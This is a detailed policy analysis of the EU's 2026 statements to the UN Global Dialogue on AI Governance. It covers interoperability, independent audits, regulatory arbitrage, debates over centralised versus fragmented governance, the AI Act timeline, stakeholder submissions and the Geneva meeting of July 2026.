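The EU delivered its long statement in New York on 14 May, at an informal session on the content of the Dialogue. Daphné Barbotte of the EU's delegation to the UN discussed the Co-Chairs' four clusters in English, then existing policies in Spanish, and finally plans for after Geneva in French.

In April the EU mainly asked for coherence among international initiatives, and it mentioned the compatibility and interoperability of governance approaches only in a long list of subjects for the Dialogue. In May it called compatibility and interoperability one of the main objectives and explained why.

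| | 8 April | 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| What should fit together | Mainly international initiatives, with governance approaches as one subject among many | Governance approaches as a main objective, and international initiatives too |
| Main reason | Avoiding further fragmentation | Preventing regulatory arbitrage |
| Common basis | Four principles, including the primacy of international law | Shared binding principles, notably human rights law |
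| Practical means | None specified | Shared methods for audits, certification and evaluation |

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. A developer might build and test a risky system in a country that requires no safety tests, then offer it online everywhere else. Better coordination among the OECD, the G7 and the UN would not stop such a developer, who is exploiting a difference between two countries' laws. The European Union was most concerned about arbitrage over "systemic and universal risks", a phrase it did not define. It also hoped that compatible approaches would spread good practice and make it easier to use AI responsibly across borders.

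The EU asked only for "a certain level of compatibility", but wanted this to build on "existing binding frameworks", which it did not list. International human rights law is one, since the EU named it in the next paragraph. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is another candidate, because the EU ratified it the day after Barbotte spoke. However, it would have been an odd choice, since too few states had ratified it for it to take effect. The EU did not mention its own AI Act, which is also binding, and other governments would have interpreted a proposal to build on that act quite differently.

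The EU then called for a baseline of "shared binding principles and guardrails" that could serve as a reference point for different national systems. It accepted that countries would make different choices because of their legal traditions, levels of development and social values, so it was not calling for harmonisation. How ambitious the proposal was depends on whether the baseline would go beyond "international human rights law", which the EU introduced with the word "notably". If it would not, the EU was asking states to apply to AI what they have already accepted, and human rights treaties bind only the states that have ratified them. Any further binding guardrails would need a new treaty or something close to one. The Dialogue cannot adopt a treaty, and the EU did not propose negotiating one elsewhere.

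The EU repeated its April request about initiatives in milder form. It said discussions on interoperability could "ideally pave the way" for a stronger "articulation" of the many international initiatives, by which it seems to have meant coordinating them so that each does what it is good at.

### Verifiable trust

The most practical part of the EU's statement, under the heading of "verifiable trust", dealt with details such as which tests companies must run. Countries that agree on principles can still differ on these details. For example, two countries can both hold that hiring software must not discriminate but require different bias tests, with different pass marks.

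The EU argued that trust in AI cannot rest only on companies' assessments of themselves or on what they choose to disclose, and that outsiders must be able to check a system throughout its life. It named three requirements for this, auditability, traceability and validation, but did not explain them further. For hiring software, auditability would roughly mean that an independent examiner can get access to the records and the system itself. Traceability would mean that the examiner can reconstruct how the software ranked a particular applicant, including which version was running at the time and what data it used. Validation would mean testing whether the software does what its maker claims, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The EU wanted to draw on established practice in cybersecurity, safety engineering and risk assurance, where outside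 checks are familiar.

The EU was asking the Dialogue to promote stricter checks than its own law requires for many high-risk systems, though it did not ask to abolish self-assessment. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, for example, a company that sells hiring software in the EU, a use the Act classes as high-risk, may check its own compliance before sale without an outside body.

The EU wanted governments and others to converge on shared audit methods, approaches to certification and ways of evaluating high-risk systems, and called this "a concrete and high-value output of the Dialogue". A shared audit method would have to settle what an auditor may see, how many cases to test and what counts as failure. Nobody could write one in a two-hour thematic discussion, but participants could plausibly have compared methods already in use and asked technical standards bodies to work on the differences.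 Even then, each government would have to decide whether to accept a foreign auditor's report.

Independent checking also requires people who can do it. The EU made a similar point under the second cluster, where it called capacity-building a foundation for interoperability and warned that without it even well-designed policies might never be put into practice. A country with no qualified auditors would have to rely on foreign certificates or the company's own claims, whatever methods the Dialogue endorsed.

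Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* interpreted the statement as a sign that the global debate was moving from broad principles to implementation. This fits the passages on audits, but it fits the binding baseline less well because the EU left the baseline's content and legal form open.

### Judging the existing initiatives

In April the EU had asked the Dialogue to acknowledge existing initiatives and make them coherent. In May it asked for an honest assessment of which mechanisms had worked, which had duplicated effort and where real gaps remained. It named UNESCO, ITU, the UN Development Programme and the UN human rights office and, outside the UN, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, the Hiroshima Process and the AI summits. Under the second cluster, it made a similar request about support for capacity-building and included the OECD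 among the bodies it named.

The complaint about fragmented forums had mostly lacked evidence that particular bodies were doing the same work, and such a review would have provided it. If a review found that two organisations were each helping the same ministry write an AI strategy, their members could ask one of them to stop.

But the EU didn't say who would carry out the review or by what standard, and it named no mechanism it thought had failed. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the heads of ITU and UNESCO appeared at the opening in Geneva as leaders of the Dialogue's joint secretariat, so two of the bodies under review were also helping to run the meeting. The organisations' own submissions would be a poor substitute for an independent assessment, since few are likely to say that their work is redundant.

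The EU also wanted the Dialogue to turn these bodies' principles into workable commitments for UN members. Many developing countries had never endorsed the OECD's principles or the Hiroshima Process, and could reasonably have objected to commitments based on texts they had no part in writing.

The EU partly anticipated this by saying it would especially welcome contributions from regional bodies and countries that had developed their approaches outside the EU and OECD frameworks. It mentioned the African Union's continental strategy, the governance frameworks of ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) and the national experience of developing countries, and described these as knowledge the Dialogue needed. It had made no such invitation in April. The EU also offered to share its experience of harmonising digital policy among its member states. That experience is relevant but hard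 to copy, because the UN has no equivalent of the EU institutions that can make law for all members.

Elsewhere in the statement, the EU took up several concerns of developing countries. It wanted the Dialogue to discuss who controls the data, computing power and value chains behind AI. It pointed out that systems trained mainly on a few languages give less accurate and more expensive results to speakers of other languages. It also supported helping developing countries build "sovereign capacity across the full AI stack", meaning their own capabilities at every level from computing infrastructure to applications. As in April, it offered no money for this.

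### Human rights and their safeguards

The Co-Chairs' fourth cluster combined the resolution's topic of human rights with its topic of transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems. The EU had "reservations" about putting the two on the same footing. It argued that human rights involve binding obligations and cover every right that AI might affect, while transparency, accountability and oversight are mainly procedural and technical safeguards, whose main purpose should be to help enforce those obligations.

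A company could meet two of the safeguards and still violate the right they are supposed to protect. It might publish exactly how its hiring software ranks applicants and have a manager approve every ranking, while the software still discriminates against women. Spending two hours on disclosure requirements could also leave little time for rights that transparency does less to protect. The EU was worried, for example, about the effects of AI-enabled surveillance on free expression, freedom of assembly and the safety of journalists. Surveillance of a demonstration could deter people from attending even if the government were entirely open about it.

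The objection fits badly with the EU's request five weeks earlier, when it proposed a title for the cluster that also used "and" to join human rights with an accountable, transparent and human-centric approach. In May the EU asked for the difference to be "better reflected in the proposed clustering" but did not offer a new arrangement. One solution would have been to move the safeguards to the third cluster, on safe and trustworthy AI, which the EU described as closely linked to the fourth. That would have given human rights their own session but packed safety, interoperability and oversight into the same two hours.

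In April the EU had asked the Dialogue to address child safety. It now wanted the protection of children and older people to be treated as "a separate, frontline issue", covering harmful AI-generated content, manipulative algorithms and the exploitation of their data. It also called the online protection of women and girls an absolute priority.

Another new subject was agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, writing and running code or making purchases, with limited human supervision. The EU said such systems raise problems of accountability, oversight and control that existing frameworks do not yet adequately address. If an agent books the wrong supplier after consulting three other companies' software, it may be hard to establish whose mistake it was. The EU raised the subject under capacity-building rather than safety because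 it wanted institutions to prepare for governing agents. It proposed no particular rule for them.

### Keeping the work going until May 2027

The first and second Dialogues were ten months apart, and the EU proposed several ways to use the interval.

The EU proposed that the participants in a thematic session could form an informal, self-run group to continue the discussion, on the Co-Chairs' initiative and with the help of existing coordination mechanisms. People who had missed the session could also join. Regular consultations on the Dialogue's main themes, open to all member states and stakeholders, would maintain momentum from July 2026 to May 2027 and feed into the in-person meetings. The EU also suggested a roadmap that would put the Dialogue at the centre of a coherent approach to global AI governance and set out how it helps existing forums complement each other. This roadmap was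 the closest the EU came to a plan for the coherence it had requested in April.

Camelli and de Mooij had already made a similar suggestion in January, proposing that the months before the second Dialogue be used to deepen the discussions, consolidate areas of agreement and prepare contributions to a roadmap. IRCAI, an AI research centre under the auspices of UNESCO, reported that a consultation with the Co-Chairs had also touched on action between the two meetings.

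The EU wanted the Co-Chairs' summary to connect the two Dialogues, record where participants agreed and differed, and collect the good practices and possible solutions they proposed. It also favoured a structured analysis of the areas where international frameworks are incomplete or inadequate, and a recommended agenda for work between the meetings, so that later UN discussions would not have to start over each time. This would have helped with the "common understandings" due in 2027, since governments could have begun with a list of known disagreements.

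These proposals were more modest than the EU's April demand for a follow-up mechanism to track whether governments carried out agreed principles. The EU did not repeat that demand on 14 May, and the Co-Chairs could have started on most of the new proposals without another decision by the General Assembly.

The proposed four thematic groups and series of consultations would also mean many more meetings, and the Group of 77 and China had already complained that its small delegations could not cover parallel sessions. If the groups ran themselves, the participants with the most staff and time would probably lead them. The United Nations described López and Tammsaar as Co-Chairs of the 2026 Dialogue, so any work they started might depend on successors who had not agreed to it.

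### Questions for the Scientific Panel

On 19 June the General Assembly held its first question session with the Scientific Panel's Co-Chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Barbotte again spoke for the European Union and mostly asked questions. The Panel had existed only since March and was due to report in July, so the EU asked for its main conclusions so far, the gaps in the evidence and the risks the Panel thought diplomats were underestimating. The EU also asked whether the Panel would give equal attention to robots, industrial AI and models that do not process language, since many reports cover only large language models and the prospect of human-level AI.

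A yearly report, the EU pointed out, cannot keep pace with AI. It asked about rapid assessments between reports and suggested nine topics for the shorter thematic briefs that the resolution allows:

- recent developments in AI;
- the environment;
- human rights due diligence, meaning how organisations check for and prevent harm to people's rights;
- education;
- the labour market;
- the impact on children;
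- cybersecurity;
- malicious use by non-state actors;
- AI's positive contribution to development and well-being.

None of the nine covers interoperability or methods of auditing AI, although the EU had called convergence on such methods a high-value output only five weeks earlier. Within its mandate, the Panel could have reviewed the evidence on which audits detect faults and how far the results of different methods agree. A brief on the subject would have given the next Dialogue something definite to discuss.

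Several of the EU's questions concerned the Panel's independence. Many members have ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and the EU wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations. It asked how the Panel would settle scientific disagreements and show them in the report. It also asked how the Panel, given its non-prescriptive mandate, would tell governments about a finding that clearly called for action.

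India was more cautious about the Panel's role. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), wanted the Panel's work to stay "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States". The thematic briefs fall within that mandate, but quick advice on what governments should do might not. The EU also asked how the findings would feed into the Dialogue. The Dialogue was to open 17 days later, so the EU's questions could influence the presentation in Geneva more easily than the research behind the first report.

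## The arguments for and against a UN role in making AI rules coherent

On 7 July 2026, the second day of the Geneva meeting, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, set out the problems caused by fragmentation more systematically than the EU had. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, he calls fragmentation the opposite of interoperability, so he was referring to rules, not the number of forums. He listed regulatory arbitrage, gaps in accountability, the expense of complying with several sets of rules, and weaker states' dependence on foreign rules, but gave no figures for any of them.

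### Four costs of fragmented rules

Regulatory arbitrage, which the EU stressed in May, begins when a company finds it cheaper to move than to comply with a rule. People in the country with weaker oversight then bear more of the risk, and governments that fear losing companies may weaken their own rules.

There is little evidence of how often AI companies move to avoid regulation. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that as the EU's AI Act takes effect "deployment shifts to less regulated jurisdictions". It gave no example, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply. The Global South Alliance warned of "ethics dumping", the use of experimental AI in countries without regulations, but also named no case. There are precedents in other fields. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026),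 in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites stem-cell research, where the United States fell behind after a moratorium in 2001.

Developers of the most advanced models also cannot easily move to countries with lax rules. The Costa Rican co-chair of Gill's session said that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States held roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. A developer gains little from moving to a country that has lax rules but no large data centres. Testing or selling a finished product there is much easier, so arbitrage is more likely at that stage.

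Accountability gaps arise because several companies can be involved in making and using one AI product. Suppose a company in one country trains a language model, a company in a second country turns it into hiring software, and an employer in a third uses the software to reject an applicant. The applicant may be able to sue the employer, but the fault may lie in the model, and its developer may owe the applicant nothing under the law of its own country or the employer's. *Who Governs the Machine* (2026), a paper on how companies control the digital identities of AI systems, notes that no body above the individual company can resolve conflicts between countries' requirements. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complained that some national laws do not clearly separate the duties of developers from those of businesses that use their systems.

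Neither source reports how many people were harmed and found no one to hold responsible, so the size of this problem is unknown. Identical laws would narrow the gap but not close it, because the applicant would still need a court with jurisdiction over a foreign developer.

The evidence is best for the third cost, compliance, though it is not very good. The OECD said that differences in definitions, risk classes and reporting requirements can raise costs for developers and users and may slow the spread of useful AI, especially among small firms. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, a large Indian IT company, gave an example in Geneva. He said that "transparency" in an international technical standard means that a company can explain its model, while under the AI Act it means keeping evidence such as system logs. A company that has done one still has to do the other. But Infosys can afford compliance staff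 in many countries, so its experience is not much evidence of how small firms are affected.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, the closest available figure for the cost of fragmentation. The higher figure is about 4% of a year's sales for a company that sells €1 million and 0.004% for one that sells €1 billion, so fixed costs weigh more on small firms. However, the estimate covers compliance with a single law, while the cost of fragmentation is only the extra work caused by a second law's differences from the first. If the second law cost €30,000 to meet from scratch and a company could reuse two thirds of its EU paperwork, the extra cost would be €10,000. No one seems to have measured this amount for real laws. Many small firms also sell in only one country and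 pay nothing for fragmentation directly, although it may deter some of them from selling abroad.

The last problem Gill raised was dependence on other countries' rules. A government with few specialists cannot easily write its own AI rules, so it may copy those of a large market. The copied rules may require auditors and laboratories that the country does not have, so its companies have to pay foreign ones. If the government does not copy the rules, Gill said, the country risks exclusion from global data flows, trade and investment.

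The Costa Rican co-chair gave figures on the inequality behind this argument. Fewer than one third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. In 2025, 5G mobile networks reached 70% of people in Asia and the Pacific and 12% in Africa. Africa attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024. But these figures measure capacity, and the gaps would remain if every country had the same AI law. No one at the session estimated how much trade or investment a country loses by keeping different rules. The argument can also work against a push for coherence, because aligning rules around a dominant framework could deepen the dependence Gill described.

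All four problems are reasons to make rules work together, but not all of them require the UN. The EU, the United States, Japan and a few other large markets could remove much of the compliance cost by accepting each other's tests, and could settle many questions of responsibility in the same way. Such a deal might not stop arbitrage, because one large gap in coverage may be enough to attract companies that want to avoid rules. It also wouldn't reduce poorer countries' dependence, since it would give them one more text to accept or reject. Chesterman considers the need for worldwide coverage perhaps the strongest argument for including more countries.

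### The case for several forums

Scholars have mostly debated the related question of how much of AI governance one international body should control. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) gave an early answer in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, based on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the environment covered by hundreds of separate agreements.

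They found two main advantages in centralisation. A central body has the power to settle conflicts, which scattered bodies often lack. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. A single body also saves money and travel. Each separate forum needs its own experts, and poorer countries and civil society groups cannot attend every meeting.

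One argument against a UN role is that large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In talks that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Smaller, like-minded groups can move faster, which matters for a technology that changes every few months. Relying on a central body can also be risky. If it fails, everything it oversees suffers, and if it survives without achieving much, it may block better efforts.

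Cihon and colleagues also described a trade-off in which an agreement can have many members or strict obligations, but seldom both. Negotiators gave the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change few legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate. The United States left anyway, and the remaining members kept the weaker agreement. A UN text on AI that every government could accept might be similarly weak, and governments could then cite it as a reason not to go further.

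The history was mixed on two points. When there are several forums, governments can pick the one that suits them. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, and got a treaty that the original forum had not produced. Scattered institutions also sometimes coordinate without a central authority. Many separate trade deals eventually came together in the WTO, though this took decades. The three scholars concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and proposed monitoring whether AI institutions contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. Six years later, in May, the EU suggested something similar when it asked for an honest assessment of existing mechanisms.

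The Dialogue has so little authority that most of these dangers do not apply to it. It can't impose a bad rule, and if it failed, the OECD and the Council of Europe would continue their work. But it also can't settle a conflict between two bodies, which is the main benefit of a central institution. It resembles the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that, according to Cihon and colleagues, has no mandate even to consolidate principles. The "common understandings" planned for 2027 would go somewhat further, and the trade-off between breadth and depth will matter most for them.

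*From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds to the case for several centres of rule-making. It argues that overlapping jurisdictions can try different rules and so find out sooner what works locally, and that dispersed power is harder for special interests to capture. The second point is less certain. Cihon and colleagues agreed that a single body gives lobbyists a single target, but noted that the strongest players can afford to send people to every forum. Trying different rules also helps only if someone compares the results, which the Dialogue could do without any power to make rules.

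Most of these writers want some coordination. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes it for existential risks, basic rights and interoperability, and leaves societies free to differ elsewhere. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) also expects a network of governments, companies and other groups to suit AI better than a hierarchy. These positions are close to the EU's May statement, which accepted national differences above a shared baseline. Deciding what belongs in that baseline is the hard part, because a government can call almost any AI rule a matter of basic rights or national choice.

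Two other works question how much the design of institutions matters. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) finds that the theory of overlapping institutions describes the governance of commercial AI reasonably well, but argues that strategic AI belongs to rival security blocs with incompatible aims. The Dialogue avoids part of this problem by excluding military AI, although a model built for business can have military uses. Chesterman's essay reviews a 2025 book in which Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, defends a fragmented but evolving system. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, finds this defence too hopeful. In his view, a few companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, and rearranging forums would not change that by itself. He grants that states still have real power, for example through US controls on chip exports. If he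 is right, the Dialogue could make governments' statements coherent and still have little effect on the most advanced AI.

### One more forum

Adding another forum seems a strange remedy for having too many. Business and civil society groups both raised this worry in spring 2025. The *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) from ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation that works on freedom of expression, warned that without coordination there could be "further fragmentation", the phrase the EU used a year later. By March 2026, ARTICLE 19 wanted the Dialogue to create coherence "in a fragmented AI governance landscape" (*Informal Stakeholder Consultation AI Dialogue 18 Mar 2026*, 2026). The two positions are consistent, because a new forum may either connect the existing ones or compete with them for the same officials' time. Cihon and colleagues had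 warned that centralising could use up scarce political attention and draw discussion away from more experienced bodies.

The usual reply is that only the Dialogue includes every state. CFG calls it the only universal forum for cooperation on AI governance. The best evidence for this is a 2025 study of more than a hundred AI governance institutions, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) summarises. It found that they were concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised. The concentration in Europe supports a forum open to everyone, but the weak specialisation suggests that many institutions already do similar work, which is a reason to be wary of adding another.

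The word "only" needs some qualification, because nearly every country could already discuss AI at UNESCO, which has 194 member states by CFG's count. Those states have had a common text on the ethics of AI since 2021. The Dialogue does cover more subjects, and it gives companies and civil society a regular place beside governments. Membership also doesn't guarantee commitment. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, has called the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. Governments that dislike the existing bodies can also build rival ones, and China has proposed one, which the WAICO paper describes.

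The UN's universal membership is a good answer to the complaint that many countries have no say in AI rules, but a weaker one to the complaint about duplication. Whether that second complaint holds depends on whether the Dialogue reduces other forums' work or adds to it.

### The EU's own interest

The EU has a stake in how others define coherence. It already has a comprehensive binding law on AI, so its own companies had less to fear than most when it asked in May for compatibility built on "existing binding frameworks". If other countries adopted requirements like those of the AI Act, companies in the EU could reuse their paperwork abroad while foreign competitors adapted to the new rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* describes regulatory alignment as a possible form of soft power, in which countries that get others to accept shared frameworks gain influence over the whole field. *Who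 Governs the Machine* counts the foreign reach of the AI Act among the ways states use AI governance to compete.

However, in December 2026 much of the Act does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

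| Rules | Apply from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Most transparency duties, and the start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Just in force |
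| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

The postponement weakens the suspicion that the EU was offering the world a finished model. When it called in May for shared ways of evaluating high-risk systems, its own legislators were about to delay the rules for such systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on how AI providers manage quality, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. The EU could not settle these details in three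 years even with a common legislature and court, so a UN meeting, which has neither, is unlikely to do it faster.

Critics in Europe also dispute the model. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. A government outside the EU could reasonably wait to see which rules the EU keeps before aligning with them.

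The Act nevertheless reaches well beyond Europe. Article 2 covers any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the output is used in the EU. According to Recital 22, this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the law by running a system abroad and sending back only the results. The recital's wording, output "intended" for use in the EU, is narrower than the article's. From December 2027, a recruiter in Lisbon will not be able to avoid the rules on hiring software by having a firm in Nairobi rank its applicants, and the Nairobi firm will have duties of its own.

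The European Commission gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the EU's AI rules on providers of the most advanced models. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on assessing and reducing the risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Few notable models come from Europe, so the EU is already influencing foreign developers without the UN's help.

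But the Act protects people in the EU, not everyone affected by a European company. If such a company sells hiring software only in Kenya, for jobs there, the sale appears to fall outside Article 2. The Act therefore limits arbitrage that would harm Europeans, but does much less about the "ethics dumping" that the Global South Alliance fears.

Defenders of the EU's position can reply that a baseline in international human rights law is not EU law. Most states have accepted at least some of the main human rights treaties, and such a baseline has support outside Europe. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Calls for Inclusive, Rights-Based AI Governance Ahead of UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that a coalition co-led by a research centre in Delhi asked for governance grounded in international human rights frameworks. By the time of the session summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum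 #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action*, 21 countries had endorsed a statement on AI and human rights by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

This reply is convincing for principles but less so for details. Human rights law forbids discrimination but doesn't specify how an auditor should test for it. Governments that want a method will look for a ready-made one, and the AI Act and its future standards are an obvious source. At the session on the Freedom Online Coalition's statement, speakers named the AI Act among the important next steps. The EU could answer the suspicion by showing that it would accept another country's method where the result is equally good.

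### What other organisations asked for

Nearly every organisation that wrote to the Co-Chairs favoured coherence, but they disagreed about its purpose and about whether governments should make binding commitments.

| Organisation | Coherence | Preferred rules | Prohibited uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Connect existing efforts and reuse agreed definitions | Practical, non-prescriptive guidance | None proposed |
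| CCIA | Share good practice and avoid duplication | National rules based on voluntary standards | None proposed |
| Global Digital Rights Coalition | Shared baselines without uniformity | Rules that comply with human rights law | Red lines and moratoria |
| Global South Alliance | Shared baselines without uniformity | Rights-based rules suited to each country | Agreed red lines and moratoria |
| Global Digital Justice Forum | Links with existing UN digital processes | Binding standards of public accountability | Moratoria and prohibitions |

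Of the five, the OECD came closest to the EU's April request. It wanted the Dialogue to avoid duplication, bring existing work to a wider audience and use common terms, including the OECD's definitions of an "AI system" and an "AI incident". Common definitions are useful because two regulators cannot compare incident reports if they count different events. But the OECD, like the EU, also has an interest in the outcome. If the Dialogue adopted its terms, the OECD would remain the main reference point for countries that never joined it.

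CCIA cited fragmentation to argue for lighter rules. It said that divergent laws raise costs, especially for small firms, and recommended that countries base their regulation on voluntary standards from international bodies where industry takes part. It did not want the Dialogue to seek "binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes", so it would not have welcomed the EU's shared binding principles even if they had made national laws more alike. CCIA also listed barriers such as requirements to store data locally, disclose source code or pay for training data. Some of these would remain barriers even if every country adopted them identically, so its complaint is partly about how strict the rules are, not just how much they differ.

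The Global Digital Rights Coalition agreed with the EU that governance models should work together without becoming uniform, and that human rights law should be the common ground. The Global South Alliance said much the same, in places almost word for word. Both went further than the EU by asking for "red lines" against unacceptable uses of AI. They also wanted to act on the UN human rights office's call for moratoria on high-risk AI systems while governments develop the capacity to regulate them. The AI Act bans some practices outright, but it generally lets companies sell high-risk systems that meet its requirements.

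The Alliance also argued for interoperability on the ground that, without common standards, poorer countries become locked in to one supplier's technology and cannot move up the AI value chain. Its model was climate governance, in which states, cities and international bodies act separately but draw on a common scientific body. This is close to the scholars' case for several centres, and the Scientific Panel could serve as such a body for AI.

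The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition focused on the Global South, gave interoperability the least weight and left it out of its four priorities, though it suggested discussing "global regulatory coherence". Like the EU, it wanted binding standards, and it rejected voluntary safety commitments outright. It differed from the EU mainly in invoking "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations that all states share a problem but some have greater obligations than others. The Forum justified this by citing the long-term harm that the digital economy has done to the South.

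How well this principle fits the EU's baseline depends on which duties would differ. If rich countries had to pay more for research and computing power, all countries could still apply the same safeguards. The Forum did propose international public funding for AI centres in the South. If poorer countries could instead ask less of AI companies, this might create the arbitrage the EU wanted to prevent. The Forum's demand for binding standards suggests it meant the first version, but it did not say so.

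### China, India and the African Group

No known statement from before July by China, India or the African Group at the UN responds directly to the EU's request for coherence. The closest is the position of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that includes India and nearly all African states. The bloc wanted a strong role for governments, more time for ministers to speak and help for developing countries to build their own AI policies. These requests don't conflict with compatible rules, but they give priority to building capacity, and a government that has not yet written its AI law has few rules to make compatible with those of others.

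Their individual statements add only a little. In February China called capacity-building a "core issue" for the Scientific Panel, and in June India wanted the Panel to stay within the mandate member states had agreed. India's caution might extend to a UN project on common audit methods, though its ambassador was speaking about the Panel, not the Dialogue. The Global Digital Justice Forum also recommended a statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and South Africa, and praised the statement's focus on "development sovereignty". A government that holds this view could welcome compatible rules but still reject a baseline it did not help write.

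## The Geneva meeting of July 2026 and what became of the EU's requests

Delegations from 163 countries took part in the first Dialogue, at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's website for the Dialogue. By that count, at least 30 of the 193 member states sent nobody. On the last afternoon, Co-Chair Rein Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Co-Chairs' later summary put attendance at over 3,000, including more than 60 ministers. Presumably some people registered and did not come.

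Linda Bonyo, who runs the African organisation Lawyers Hub and co-chaired the session on human rights, named two people who could not attend because they were refused visas, one of them an AI worker. She said the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get to Geneva, while some others had spent only €200.

The United States took part at working level. Its speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science and technology office, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Strickland called voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach to AI security agile enough to meet new challenges without stifling innovation. She had not repeated the February charge that the UN was overreaching when her time ran out. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026)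 correctly describes the US position as "peripheral", but its reference to "the absence of the United States" is not quite right.

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke for China on the first day. By comparison, Germany, India and the United Kingdom sent ministers to speak, and Iceland sent its president. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), Jia wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. In Xinhua's account, the speech was about capacity-building and did not address whether countries' AI rules fit together.

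### More speeches and more discussion

The final programme changed the Co-Chairs' April draft in ways that gave both the EU and the Group of 77 and China a little of what they wanted. The hours below come from the session list published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade.

| Type of session | Hours in the April draft | Hours in the final programme |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by high-level government representatives | 2.5 | 3.5 |
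| Plenaries for governments and other participants together | 4 | 2.5 |
| Presentation of the Scientific Panel's report | 1 | 1 |
| Discussion with other AI governance initiatives | 1.5, including a summary of day one | 1.5 |
| Thematic discussions, two at a time | 4 | 5 |
| Opening and closing ceremonies | 1 | About 1.5 |

Excluding the ceremonies, plenary time fell from nine hours to eight and a half, and thematic discussions rose from four hours to five. They may have risen to six, because a co-chair of one first-day discussion said it had lasted three hours, not the two listed. Governments gained an hour for speeches, as the Group of 77 and China had asked, but not the single uninterrupted session the group wanted. The hour came from the plenaries that governments shared with everyone else, which were cut by more than that.

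Even with the extra hour, there was not enough time for everyone to speak. On the second afternoon, 27 speakers, including one for the EU, read statements one after another for 90 minutes. The Co-Chairs then closed the list, apologised to those still waiting and asked them to email their texts. In the second cluster's discussion, on capacity and access, 43 speakers had about four minutes each, if it did last three hours. Three legal scholars remarked that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues" in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

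### What the Scientific Panel reported

Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa presented the Scientific Panel's preliminary report on the first morning. As Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the Panel's central problem is that governments need evidence before they act, but once the evidence is clear it may be too late. The Panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind.

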